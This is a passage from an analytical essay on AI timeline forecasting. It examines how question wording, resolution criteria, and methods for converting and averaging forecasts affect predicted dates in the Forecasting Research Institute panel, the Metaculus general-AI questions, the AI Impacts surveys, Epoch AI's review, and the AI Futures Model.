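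By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question but can't show how panelists understood it.

The institute still defended asking about the panel, telling titotal that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. Ezra Karger, a coauthor of the report, added that a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happened, and that it is useful to have him predict what his peers will say. titotal replied that the answer to a single question can't separate a person's view of AI from her view of the panel. Someone who trusts the panel and sees a 50% chance of rapid progress would give the same answer as someone who thinks panelists choose at random between two options. titotal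 suggests asking for the direct probability as well, even though nobody can score it, and then asking one or two scoreable questions about the panel.

The 80% in the 2026 question about AGI is the probability of an event, which avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. But a reader still can't tell how much that figure reflects doubts about AI rather than doubts about the panel.

### Whether the slow scenario was slow

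Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can write literature reviews on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student, and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person roughly eight hours. It can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. AI has to do these things about as reliably as a professional and without costing more. Bouchard regards this as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and puts the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. She argues that panelists who took this scenario to be the slowest possible future may have raised their expectations to match it.

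One of the report's authors replied that the question asked only for the best match, so "slow" would still be the closest of the three scenarios if AI hardly improved by 2030. This answers the objection that the question left out stagnation, but it also changes what the percentages mean. A panelist could vote for "slow" after concluding that AI had achieved everything in that scenario or almost nothing. Similarly, "rapid" could be the best match even without any cures for cancer. The chance that "rapid" is the best match is therefore at least as high as the chance that everything in that scenario happens. The authors had agreed to add the words "best matching" to their results before the dispute over votes and chances.

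The reply doesn't rule out an effect on panelists' expectations. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, pointed out that the average answer for "slow" was only 28%, which suggests that most panelists did not find the scenario wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that if the average had been 95%, people could just as easily have argued that the wording had not swayed panelists. She is right that one version of a question cannot show the effect of its wording. Still, if most panelists had privately shared her view of the slow scenario, the wording would have had to sway them very strongly to bring the average down to 28%. The institute could measure the effect by giving a random half of the panel a version whose slowest scenario is close to no progress.

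Later evidence makes part of the slow scenario look easier to reach. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported a model with an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Completing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs by 2030 no longer seems a remote target. For household robots, Bouchard cites a median Metaculus forecast of mid-2032, but that question is about a reliable, general robot. The robots in the slow scenario work only in some homes and occasionally need human guidance, so this easier milestone could well come before 2031.

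People in the exchange also read the same description very differently. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI. If panelists still read the scenarios this differently in 2030, their votes will be split even if they agree about what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to use progress scenarios, and not only for votes. In the survey behind its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), forecasters estimated many of the risks under specific scenarios. Those forecasts don't depend on a future vote, but two people can still give different estimates because they imagine different systems when reading the same scenario.

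## Two Metaculus questions about general AI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast the date of an event and revise the forecast at any time. The site publishes a group median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In January 2020 a Metaculus user posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) followed in August with harder tests. Forecasters often call these the weak question and the strong question. By October 2026 about 1,800 people had answered the weak question and about 1,900 the strong one.

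### The two sets of criteria

Each question requires a single AI system to meet four criteria, as does the four-test question in the 2022 tournament. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* contains the weak question's original text. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the strong question on a site where people bet play money, preserves that question's older wording.

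| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret | At least 90% on average, and 75% in every subject, on a large set of questions from many fields |
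| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
| Game or robotics | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

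The weak tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the strong ones need only be possible for some humans.

Despite the names, a system could meet the strong milestone without meeting the weak one. A robot that could build the model car and talk convincingly for two hours might never have learned an Atari game. A forecaster could therefore predict an earlier date for the strong milestone without being inconsistent.

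The criteria have also changed slightly. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records the February 2026 version of the strong question, which no longer required 75% in every subject. Someone probably edited the text earlier too, because the question opened in 2020 but refers to a "circa-2021" model car. Even so, the wording has changed far less than in most long series of AI forecasts.

### How the dates moved

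| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5 years 9 months |
| Turn of 2024 to 2025 | Late 2026 | Mid-2031 | About 4½ years |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
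| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Most of the narrowing happened between the first two readings, when the strong date moved earlier by about eight years and the weak date by about two. The strong date had already been falling quickly; a year before the 2023 reading it was mid-2057, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

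Between October 2022 and October 2026, the gap in years between the two milestones shrank by three quarters, but the ratio of the waits grew. The wait for the strong milestone was about three times the wait for the weak one in 2022 and almost five times in 2026 (48 months against 10).

The public totals don't show how many people answered both questions. If someone updates their forecast for the weak question but forgets to update their old one for the strong question, the gap between the two dates changes even though their view of how the milestones relate hasn't. Readers also can't check whether each person's forecasts are coherent, as they could with a survey that published individual answers.

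### Why the easier date moved later

From around the start of 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for the weak question moved about 20 months later, even though AI did not stall. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

Part of the explanation is that time passed without the question resolving. If a forecaster's curve is *F*, and the milestone has not arrived by year *s*, her revised chance that it arrives by year *t* is

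[F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

provided she has learned nothing else. Her new median is the year in which the old curve reaches [1 + F(s)] / 2, which is always later than the old median.

In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. If one person had held that forecast, about 34% of her probability would have been on dates that had already passed by 20 June 2026, so her new median would be the date by which the original forecast reached 67%. That date is in May 2029 using a straight line between the published points, or in late 2028 using a curve that flattens over time.

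On 20 June 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 23 June 2028. This was almost 14 months later than the July 2025 date, but the passage of time without general AI arriving should alone have moved it 19 to 24 months later. Forecasters had apparently become more optimistic about general AI arriving soon, even though their median date moved later.

From around the start of 2025 until July 2026, the median stayed about two years ahead of the current date. It then moved almost a year earlier in three months. The latest Metaculus forecast is also odd because on 26 October 2026 its 25% date was 23 September 2026, which had already passed.

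Some of that probability may come from forecasts that people never updated. But forecasting a past date can also be reasonable, because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later. A forecaster may think that a qualifying system already exists but hasn't been judged yet.

### Which criteria remain unmet

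Opinions about which criterion is hardest have reversed since 2023, when it seemed to be the Turing test. In the discussion of *Is weakly general AI already possible?*, one participant called the other criteria relatively easy and joked that a text-based system might fail on the technicality of not playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. By February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick considered the game the only criterion left, according to *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026), which summarizes his post. In his view, GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test criterion, GPT-3 the Winograd schema criterion and GPT-4 the SAT criterion.

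Even if all three claims are right, they concern three different models. The question requires one "unified" system, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. This rules out a loose collection of specialised programs but doesn't specify how closely the parts must be connected, so it is unclear whether a language model that calls a separate game-playing program would qualify.

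The Turing test criterion is also hard to apply because the Loebner Prize no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the finals from the 2018 contest. Four judges each questioned every program for 25 minutes alongside a human, and a program needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The post argues that this is much harder than a fixed exam because judges can keep pressing on any weakness they find. A program also has to hide its strengths, since instantly giving the exact population of Norway, for example, would make it seem less human.

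Chance affects the result too. If a program were indistinguishable from a person, each judge could only guess, and the program would fool at least two of four judges in 69% of contests. A program that each judge correctly identified three times in four would still win silver in 26% of contests. One contest, won or lost, is therefore weak evidence of whether a system can "reliably" pass. A Metaculus question about the prize itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as ambiguous.

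The SAT criterion has a similar problem. Traders on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that large language models have probably seen many SAT questions in training, and that no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. A model could far exceed the required score and still be ineligible. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a model qualifies, because companies rarely publish their full training data.

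As with the tournament's four tests, the date therefore depends partly on whether anyone bothers to build and test a qualifying system.

Robotics may be the main source of delay in the strong question's forecast. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, four years before the strong question's date. Only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, so some of the difference could be due to who they were.

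### Who decides

Either milestone can count as reached without a public test if the developers make a confident and credible statement that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute a claim about the weak milestone, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. A vote by such a committee can resolve the strong question on its own. Metaculus administrators judge whether a Turing test for the strong question was well designed.

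A forecast can therefore include a guess about the judges, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The creator of the Manifold market about 2025 said he expected AI that he would call weakly general by the deadline, but he bet against it because he doubted that industry experts would agree. His market relied on those experts instead of Metaculus's detailed criteria, so its price, 29% at one point, is not an estimate for Metaculus's milestone.

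### The title and the fine print

A forecaster who reads only the title of the strong question might give a date for AI that can do most human work, when the forecast should depend on specific criteria, such as whether AI can assemble a model car. The weak question's original title could have caused an even larger misunderstanding, because it used the phrase "Artificial General Intelligence" for the same four tests that the question uses now.

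Metaculus had changed the title by January 2023, when the new wording appeared in the Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023). The available readings cannot isolate the effect of the new title on the forecast date, because the exact day of the change is unclear and AI forecasts moved by years during 2022. A jump in the forecast date when only the title changed would have suggested that forecasters were responding to the title.

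The edit to the strong question is another weak clue. Dropping the minimum score in each subject can only make the milestone easier, yet the forecast date moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to April 2033 in February 2026. If the edit was made during that period, either forecasters hardly noticed it or other considerations outweighed it. The latter is plausible because the best models were already doing well on test questions of this kind and the robotics criterion had not changed.

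Metaculus users can also list and vote on factors that might affect a date. For the strong question, the leading factors in February 2026 included war over Taiwan, regulation, and funding for AI companies. None concerned scale models or Turing tests, which suggests that people were thinking about AI progress in general, but the votes are poor evidence of anyone's reasoning because voters marked a collapse in funding as bringing general AI earlier.

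The drop in both dates between July and October 2026 fits either explanation. Forecasters who respond to the title rather than the criteria would revise both dates after impressive AI news, but so would careful readers who think that better general models will also be better at games and robotics. Metaculus could test the title's effect by showing new forecasters the same criteria under randomly assigned titles. If the group that saw "artificial general intelligence" gave later dates than the group that saw "a system that passes these four tests", the difference would measure that effect.

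### The strong question on Manifold

Manifold's copy of the strong question uses almost the same milestone but has a different group of forecasters. In April 2026 it had only 23 traders and an expected year of 2036.38, about three years later than Metaculus's median. It responds slowly to events. Its expected year was 2036.04 in both April and December 2025, while Metaculus's date moved about three years further into the future between early 2025 and October of that year.

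Metaculus's forecasters and Manifold's traders may not disagree, even though Manifold's published date is three years later. Manifold gives an expected year and Metaculus gives a median. An expected year is an average, so the long right tail of an AI forecast makes it later than the median. In June 2026, Metaculus's curve put a quarter of the probability before March 2029, a quarter from then to February 2033, a quarter from then to June 2041 and the rest later or never. Taking the midpoint of each of the first three periods, and assuming an average of 2049 for the last quarter, gives an expected year of 2036.4, the same as Manifold's. If the Metaculus forecasters' average for that last quarter is later than 2049, Manifold's traders are the more optimistic.

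## Converting dates with bounds and time lags

A firm that wants to know when AI could do its accountants' work will probably not find a published forecast for that milestone. It may find one for AI that can do every task, or for a system that passes four tests, and then has to convert that date into one for accountants. A cautious conversion gives a wide range of dates, and narrowing it to a single year requires an assumption about how the two milestones are related.

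### Bounds

The safest conversion uses only the ordering rule. When B entails A, the chance of B by any year is at most the chance of A, so a curve for A gives an upper bound for B and a curve for B gives a lower bound for A. Machines that can do every task (HLMI) can do an accountant's tasks. The 2023 curve from Grace and colleagues, which assumes undisrupted science, therefore implies at least a 10% chance that AI can do those tasks by 2027 and at least a 50% chance by 2047. This puts the median date for accountants' tasks at 2047 or earlier, but doesn't determine how much earlier.

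Bounding a date on both sides requires an easier milestone and a harder one. In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, conference attendees gave median dates of 2043 for AI doing 90% of paid tasks and 2068 for 99%. Their date for 95% should fall between the two, and linear interpolation gives 2057. But each percentage point in that survey added more years near the top of the scale than lower down. If the same holds between 90% and 99%, the date for 95% is earlier than 2057.

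Firm limits on the delay between two milestones also help. If regulators will take at least 5 and at most 15 years to let hospitals use a robot surgeon, the curve for use (B) must lie between two shifted copies of the curve for ability (A):

F_A(t − 15) ≤ F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t − 5)

The median date for use is then 5 to 15 years after the median date for ability, and the same goes for every other percentile.

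### Why medians do not add

Usually the lag has no firm bounds, so the forecaster has to give it its own probabilities. Let A be the year in which AI can do some job and B the year in which most employers use it for that job. Suppose she gives A a 60% chance of being 2030 and a 40% chance of being 2060. She also gives a 60% chance that adoption takes one year, since ChatGPT spread even faster than that, and a 40% chance that it takes 30 years, as factory electrification did.

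Her median for A is 2030 and her median lag is one year. Adding them gives 2031 for B, but this may not be her median for B, which depends on the joint distribution of the date and the lag.

| A arrives | Lag | B arrives | Chance if date and lag are independent | Chance if early arrival always brings the short lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | 2031 | 36% | 60% |
| 2030 | 30 years | 2060 | 24% | 0% |
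| 2060 | 1 year | 2061 | 24% | 0% |
| 2060 | 30 years | 2090 | 16% | 40% |

If the date and the lag are independent, the chance that B arrives by 2031 is 36% (0.6 × 0.6), because this requires both an early date and the short lag. The cumulative probability reaches 60% in 2060, so the median is 2060. If an early date always comes with the short lag, B has a 60% chance of arriving by 2031, and the median is 2031. The forecaster's separate beliefs about the date and the lag are the same in both cases.

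In general, the curve for B is

F_B(t) = Σ P(T_A = a) · P(lag ≤ t − a | T_A = a)

where the sum runs over every year *a* up to *t*. The second factor is the chance of a short enough lag *given* that A arrived in year *a*, and a forecast of A plus a forecast of the lag does not supply it. In the example, the median stays at 2031 as long as the chance of the short lag, given arrival in 2030, is at least five in six.

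An early A could mean either a shorter or a longer lag before B. Fast AI progress might bring A early and B soon after. But if B also depends on something separate, such as cheap robots that will take until 2060 regardless of progress in software, an earlier A makes the lag longer.

A forecaster who does not know how A's date and the lag depend on each other can still bound B's median. A arrives by its 75% date in at least three quarters of futures, and the lag is no longer than its 75% value in at least three quarters. Both are true in at least half of futures, so B's median is no later than the sum of the two 75% values. Similarly, it is no earlier than the sum of the 25% values. In the example, these bounds are 2031 and 2090, which are also the earliest and latest years in which B can arrive.

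Unlike medians, averages can be added. The average date for A is 2042 and the average lag is 12.6 years, so B's average date is in 2054 under either assumption. This is of little use for AI forecasts, because even a small chance that a milestone never happens makes its average date infinite.

### From high-level machine intelligence to superhuman AI

Grace and colleagues collected data on lags by asking respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance of further developments within 2 years and within 30. The median answers in 2023 were 10% and 60% for AI vastly better than humans at all professions, and 20% and 80% for a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress worldwide.

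The 60% chance of superhuman AI applies to the 30 years after HLMI arrives, and the pooled forecast gives HLMI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Adding 30 years to 2047 therefore does not justify forecasting a 60% chance of superhuman AI by 2077.

The answers sort the possible lags into three bands: 10% of the probability is on lags of up to 2 years, 50% on lags between 2 and 30, and 40% on longer lags or none ever ending. If *H(t)* is the pooled curve for HLMI and the lag doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance *S(t)* of superhuman AI by year *t* has these limits:

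0.1·H(t − 2) + 0.5·H(t − 30) ≤ S(t) ≤ 0.1·H(t) + 0.5·H(t − 2) + 0.4·H(t − 30)

The left side uses the longest lag each band allows, and the right side uses the shortest. The table interpolates linearly between the known points of the HLMI curve (10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110) and does the same for the question about technological progress.

| | AI vastly better at all professions | Dramatically faster technological progress |
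|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2049 | 5% to 30% | 10% to 40% |
| Chance by 2077 | 31% to 58% | 43% to 61% |
| 50% date | About 2069 to after 2140 | About 2063 to 2096 |

The range for superhuman AI is wide mainly because two-fifths of the probability is on lags that respondents gave no further detail about. A third question, at 100 years, would have narrowed it.

Linear interpolation between the two lag answers puts the median lag at about 24 years. Adding that to the median date for the earlier milestone gives 2071 for superhuman AI. But if the same interpolation is used for shorter lags, the chance of superhuman AI by 2071 is between 33% and 48%, so the true median would be later.

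These figures assume independence. If the futures with early HLMI are also those with short lags, the median for superhuman AI could be as early as 2047, the same as for HLMI. The survey offers a little evidence against a strong link. Between 2016 and 2022, the 30-year answer for superhuman AI rose from 50% to 60% while the HLMI date moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier while the lag answers did not change. If respondents strongly linked early arrival with short lags, their lag answers should have changed along with their HLMI dates. However, since people tend to answer in multiples of ten, a modest link could easily go unnoticed. Asking for the lag twice, once assuming HLMI in 2035 and once assuming it in 2070, would show whether respondents link the two.

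The shape of the lag curve is also uncertain. In another question, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. According to that argument, AI that does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A straight line between the 20% and 80% answers on technological progress gives a probability of only 26% at five years. The two questions differ in more than the time allowed, but the contrast suggests that wording affects forecasts of lags as well as dates.

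There is also some doubt about which milestone the lag leads to. Grace and colleagues describe superhuman AI as vastly better "across all professions" in their text but "in all tasks" in a chart caption, and their respondents gave very different dates for professions and tasks in the main forecasts. If "professions" is right, such AI would presumably also count as full automation of labor (FAOL), unless it cost too much to run. The lag answers would then imply at least a 31% chance of FAOL by 2077. A straight line through the FAOL group's own 20% and 50% dates (2051 and 2116) gives 32%. The two sets of answers are compatible only if AI goes from better than humans at every occupation to vastly better almost immediately.

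### A constant gap or a constant ratio

A method that assumes more takes the relation between two milestones in one survey and applies it to other forecasts. It holds constant either the gap in years between the milestones or the ratio of the waits until each one. Both versions can be tested on the HLMI and FAOL dates, because AI Impacts has asked both questions four times. The table shows the FAOL date predicted from the HLMI date in the same round and the gap or ratio from the previous round.

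| Round | FAOL date predicted from the last gap | FAOL date predicted from the last ratio | Actual FAOL date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2135 | 2123 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2151 | 2113 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2111 | 2094 | 2098 |

Neither method predicted the 2022 date well. The ratio's next two predictions were each within four years, while the gap's were off by 35 and 13 years. Two good predictions are weak evidence for a rule, especially when the ratio had just jumped from 2.7 to 3.7.

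The ratio also works better than the gap within a single round. Adding the 69-year gap between the 2023 medians to that year's 10% date for HLMI would give 2096 for FAOL, but FAOL's 10% date was 2037. The ratio was 3.5 at the 10% and 20% dates and 3.9 at the 50% dates. It is not stable at higher probabilities, reaching 9.4 at the 80% dates, but the FAOL date there is 2843, which comes from extrapolating the fitted curves.

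A constant ratio makes sense if a forecaster thinks the milestones require different amounts of the same kind of progress. If B requires four times as much progress as A, doubling the speed of progress halves both waits and doesn't change the ratio. A constant gap makes sense if B needs a fixed period of work after A, however quickly A arrives.

The ratio changes as time passes, though, even if the forecast dates stay the same. In 2023, the waits for A and B were 24 and 93 years. Ten years later, with the same forecast dates, they would be 14 and 83 years, and the ratio would have risen from 3.9 to 5.9. If the wait for A has shortened only because time has passed, multiplying it by a ratio from an old survey therefore gives too early a date for B, and on the day A arrived, this method would put B on the same day.

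A relation found for one pair of milestones may not hold for another. Between 2022 and 2026, the gap between the forecast dates for Metaculus's weak and strong general AI questions shrank, while the ratio of the waits until those dates rose from about three to almost five. The HLMI and FAOL pair is also a questionable basis for a general rule, because its ratio may reflect how people respond to the two wordings rather than how they expect AI to develop.

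### Averaging forecasts of different milestones

Many reviews combine dates without converting them. In January 2023, the research group Epoch AI published a review of ten forecasts under the joint label "TAI/AGI" (transformative AI and AGI). It included the 2022 AI Impacts survey's date for when AI could do every task, but not the survey's date for when AI could do every occupation. Other forecasts concerned Metaculus's four tests, an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5%, and the emulation of a whole human brain on a computer.

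Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted ten forecasts by how much they trusted each one. Five forecasts came from explicit models. Epoch AI took a weighted average of their probabilities, treating each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions are correct, and got a median of 2089. The other five came from people's overall judgment. Epoch AI combined these with a weighted geometric mean of the odds, which it considers the best practice for merging expert opinions, and got 2045.

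The review cautions that its sources forecast slightly different things. If all the models described the same event, their weighted average would be a probability for that event. Because the milestones differ, the average is the probability that a milestone drawn at random, according to the weights, has been reached by year *t*. The geometric mean of odds has no such simple interpretation, though it also lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

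The weights make this harder to interpret because they reflect trust in a source regardless of how closely its milestone matches what a reader means by AGI. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, had a weight of 40% among the judgment-based forecasts. The Turing test its members were asked about therefore counts for more in the 2045 date than any other milestone.

Epoch AI notes that affordable brain emulation would be transformative but that transformative AI doesn't require it. So if the emulation model is right, its 88% chance by 2100 is a minimum for transformative AI, setting aside whether emulation would be affordable. The average includes this figure as an estimate rather than a minimum, but that hardly affects the result because the model's weight is only 3%.

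Small weights can hide the effect of wording elsewhere too. The AI Impacts survey had a weight of 8%, and its HLMI curve gave a 40% chance by 2050, while its FAOL curve gave 10%. Replacing the HLMI curve with the FAOL curve would lower the judgment-based average for 2050 from 57% to about 54%. If all five forecasts had equal weights, the same swap would lower the average from about 53% to 45% and move the median date past 2050.

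*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, informally averages the views of five groups. Company leaders saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, Metaculus by 2027, Samotsvety by about 2029, published researchers by about 2032 and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament by 2047. The author gives every group some weight and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it much later.

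The overview gives a definition beside each date, which most summaries omit, but it gives the same one for Metaculus, the tournament and Samotsvety. Metaculus's strong question requires a robot to assemble a model car, the tournament's question had an Atari game instead, and Epoch AI describes Samotsvety's milestone as a Turing test alone. These differences could explain part of the 20-year gap between Metaculus and the tournament. But the robotics requirement should have made the Metaculus date later, and it was earlier, so the two groups' outlooks may differ more than their dates do.

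The forecasting company FutureSearch takes a stricter approach in a 2026 tracker, which collects forecasts from researchers who have published at least two precise dates using similar definitions of AGI and shows each person's dates separately. The wording still varies, with the chart's title referring to automating "all cognitive labor" and its caption to "most". The chart also includes Metaculus, whose main AGI questions depend on particular tests.

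### The case for averaging anyway

Adamczewski merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast with a median of 2073. He argues that readers will remember a single number whatever the researchers do. He looked at 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for either milestone, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Publishing the two dates separately had given the earlier HLMI date most of the attention. He accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable", but thinks that science always involves combining things that are only partly alike.

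His argument is strongest if the gap is a framing effect. Respondents would then have one vague expectation, and the word "task" would lead them to give an earlier date and the word "occupation" a later one. Averaging the two dates could cancel some of that distortion. But nobody knows whether the gap is a framing effect, so readers of the merged date also need the two original dates.

Averages are more useful for following changes in opinion. If the milestones, forecasters and weights stay the same, a move from 2045 to 2040 means that forecasters, on balance, expect the milestones sooner, even if it's unclear what they expect to happen in 2040. The claim by 80,000 Hours that every group has shortened its timelines in recent years doesn't depend on a shared definition either, as long as each group kept its own. But if a tracker replaces a question with one about an easier milestone, its average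 would move earlier even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

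## Converting dates with models of AI progress

Modelers of AI progress put every milestone on one scale, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, forecast how fast AI will advance along it, and read off the year in which AI will reach each milestone. This approach is meant to explain what has to happen between two milestones, which a gap or ratio from an old survey does not.

Let *x(t)* be AI's level on the scale in year *t*, and suppose that milestone A needs level *a* and milestone B needs level *b*. Each milestone arrives in the first year when *x(t)* is at least the level it needs. If *b* is higher than *a*, B can't arrive before A, however fast AI improves. A modeler who is unsure of the inputs runs many simulations with different values, and each run gives a date for every milestone. The median date for a milestone is the year by which half the runs have reached it.

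Adding a median lag to a median date doesn't generally give a median date. Simulations also avoid this problem, because each run has its own date and lag, and the modeler's assumptions determine how the two are related. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project found that 17% of runs had a strong feedback loop, in which each doubling of research speed takes at most about 70% as long as the one before. The share was 35% among runs where coding was fully automated in 2027, so early dates tend to come with short lags in this model. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if coding takes longer to automate, companies will have far more computing power by then, and progress afterward could be extremely fast.

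### The milestones of the AI Futures Model

The model's scale is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The project places five milestones on it:

| Milestone | Working definition | What sets its place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace all of a company's human coders and match what they would produce without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power | Time horizon, coding speed-up or revenue |
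| Superhuman AI researcher | Also matches the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher | Growth of research taste |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median one | Growth of research taste |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Can automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months | Rough translation from research ability |
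| Superintelligence | Can do the same, and exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional | Rough translation from research ability |

"Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. Only the automated coder milestone depends directly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The project guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, then uses its forecasting model to calculate the effective compute required to reach that horizon.

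Under the looser definition of the automated coder, a company has to choose between AI and its human engineers. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, a reader objected that no company faces this choice, and that either option would probably ruin the company, so two forecasters who disagreed about whether the milestone had arrived could not settle the matter by imagining each one. A project author accepted the criticism but replied that every alternative the group had considered seemed worse. Another reader complained that TED-AI, loosely defined as AI at least as good as top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, means nothing until somebody defines "virtually". The working definition sets the threshold at 95% of remote jobs, but readers who see only a headline date won't see that figure.

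### The authors' dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted Kokotajlo's overall medians from the group's website: December 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher and November 2028 for TED-AI. The reader also quoted October 2027 for the automated coder, but that date comes from only one of the three methods the model now uses. For the third author, Brendan Halstead, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident. In its November update, described earlier, the group predicted that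 a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

The same reader asked why Kokotajlo's date for TED-AI came a month before his date for the superhuman researcher. The definitions allow this order, as they do for superintelligence, but the group expects the opposite. This may be because the authors adjust the model's output by judgment before publishing, possibly one milestone at a time. Separate adjustments can change the order that a common scale would otherwise preserve.

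The AI Futures Project has also changed what its dates assume about deliberate slowdowns. Until August, it had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for them. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some authors assumed they did not. All the forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the apparent movement between updates may therefore come from this change, as well as from errors that the AI Futures Project has found in press accounts of its dates.

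### How a changed requirement moves a date

Suppose AI's time horizon is *h* today and doubles every *D* months. It reaches a required horizon *H* after D · log₂(H/h) months. For two requirements, *H₁* and *H₂*, today's horizon cancels out, and the difference between their dates is

date shift = D · log₂(H₂/H₁)

Each doubling of the requirement therefore delays the milestone by one doubling time.

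In the April update, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. This removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which moves the date about six months earlier at his new doubling time of four months, or almost nine months earlier at his old estimate of five and a half. His median moved by about 18 months in total, so by this calculation between a third and a half of the movement came from a new view of what the milestone requires. He made the cut because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so evidence played a part, but the cut would have moved his date even if the measured trend had not changed.

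The required success rate matters even more. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 10.7, or 3.4 doublings, which would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If that ratio holds for later models, the forecast date for a one-year horizon will be about 14 months later at 80% success than at 50%.

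Lifland provided a check on the rule when a reader asked why he and Kokotajlo disagreed. He took Kokotajlo's version of the model and replaced one input at a time with his own, as the AI Futures Project discussion records:

| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| All Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| Also a required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
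| All Lifland's | November 2029 |

The two replacements more than close the gap between the models. Most of the gap comes from the required horizon, so Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree more about what an automated coder has to do than about how fast AI is improving. Lifland thinks the milestone requires greater reliability than Kokotajlo does. He also counts the time for a task differently when many people do it in parallel.

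But the rule overstates the effect of the longer horizon. Going from 1 year to 125 takes seven doublings, or 31 months at 4.5 months each, but the model's date moved by only 14 months because the model uses a superexponential trend, in which doublings get faster. The authors reason that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length. If so, its horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen with steady doubling.

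If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes a fraction *k* of the time before it, *n* doublings take

D · (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

and even infinitely many take only D/(1 − k). The following table starts from a three-hour horizon, counts a year as 2,000 working hours, and sets *D* at four months. In the last column, *k* is 0.9, a value chosen only for illustration.

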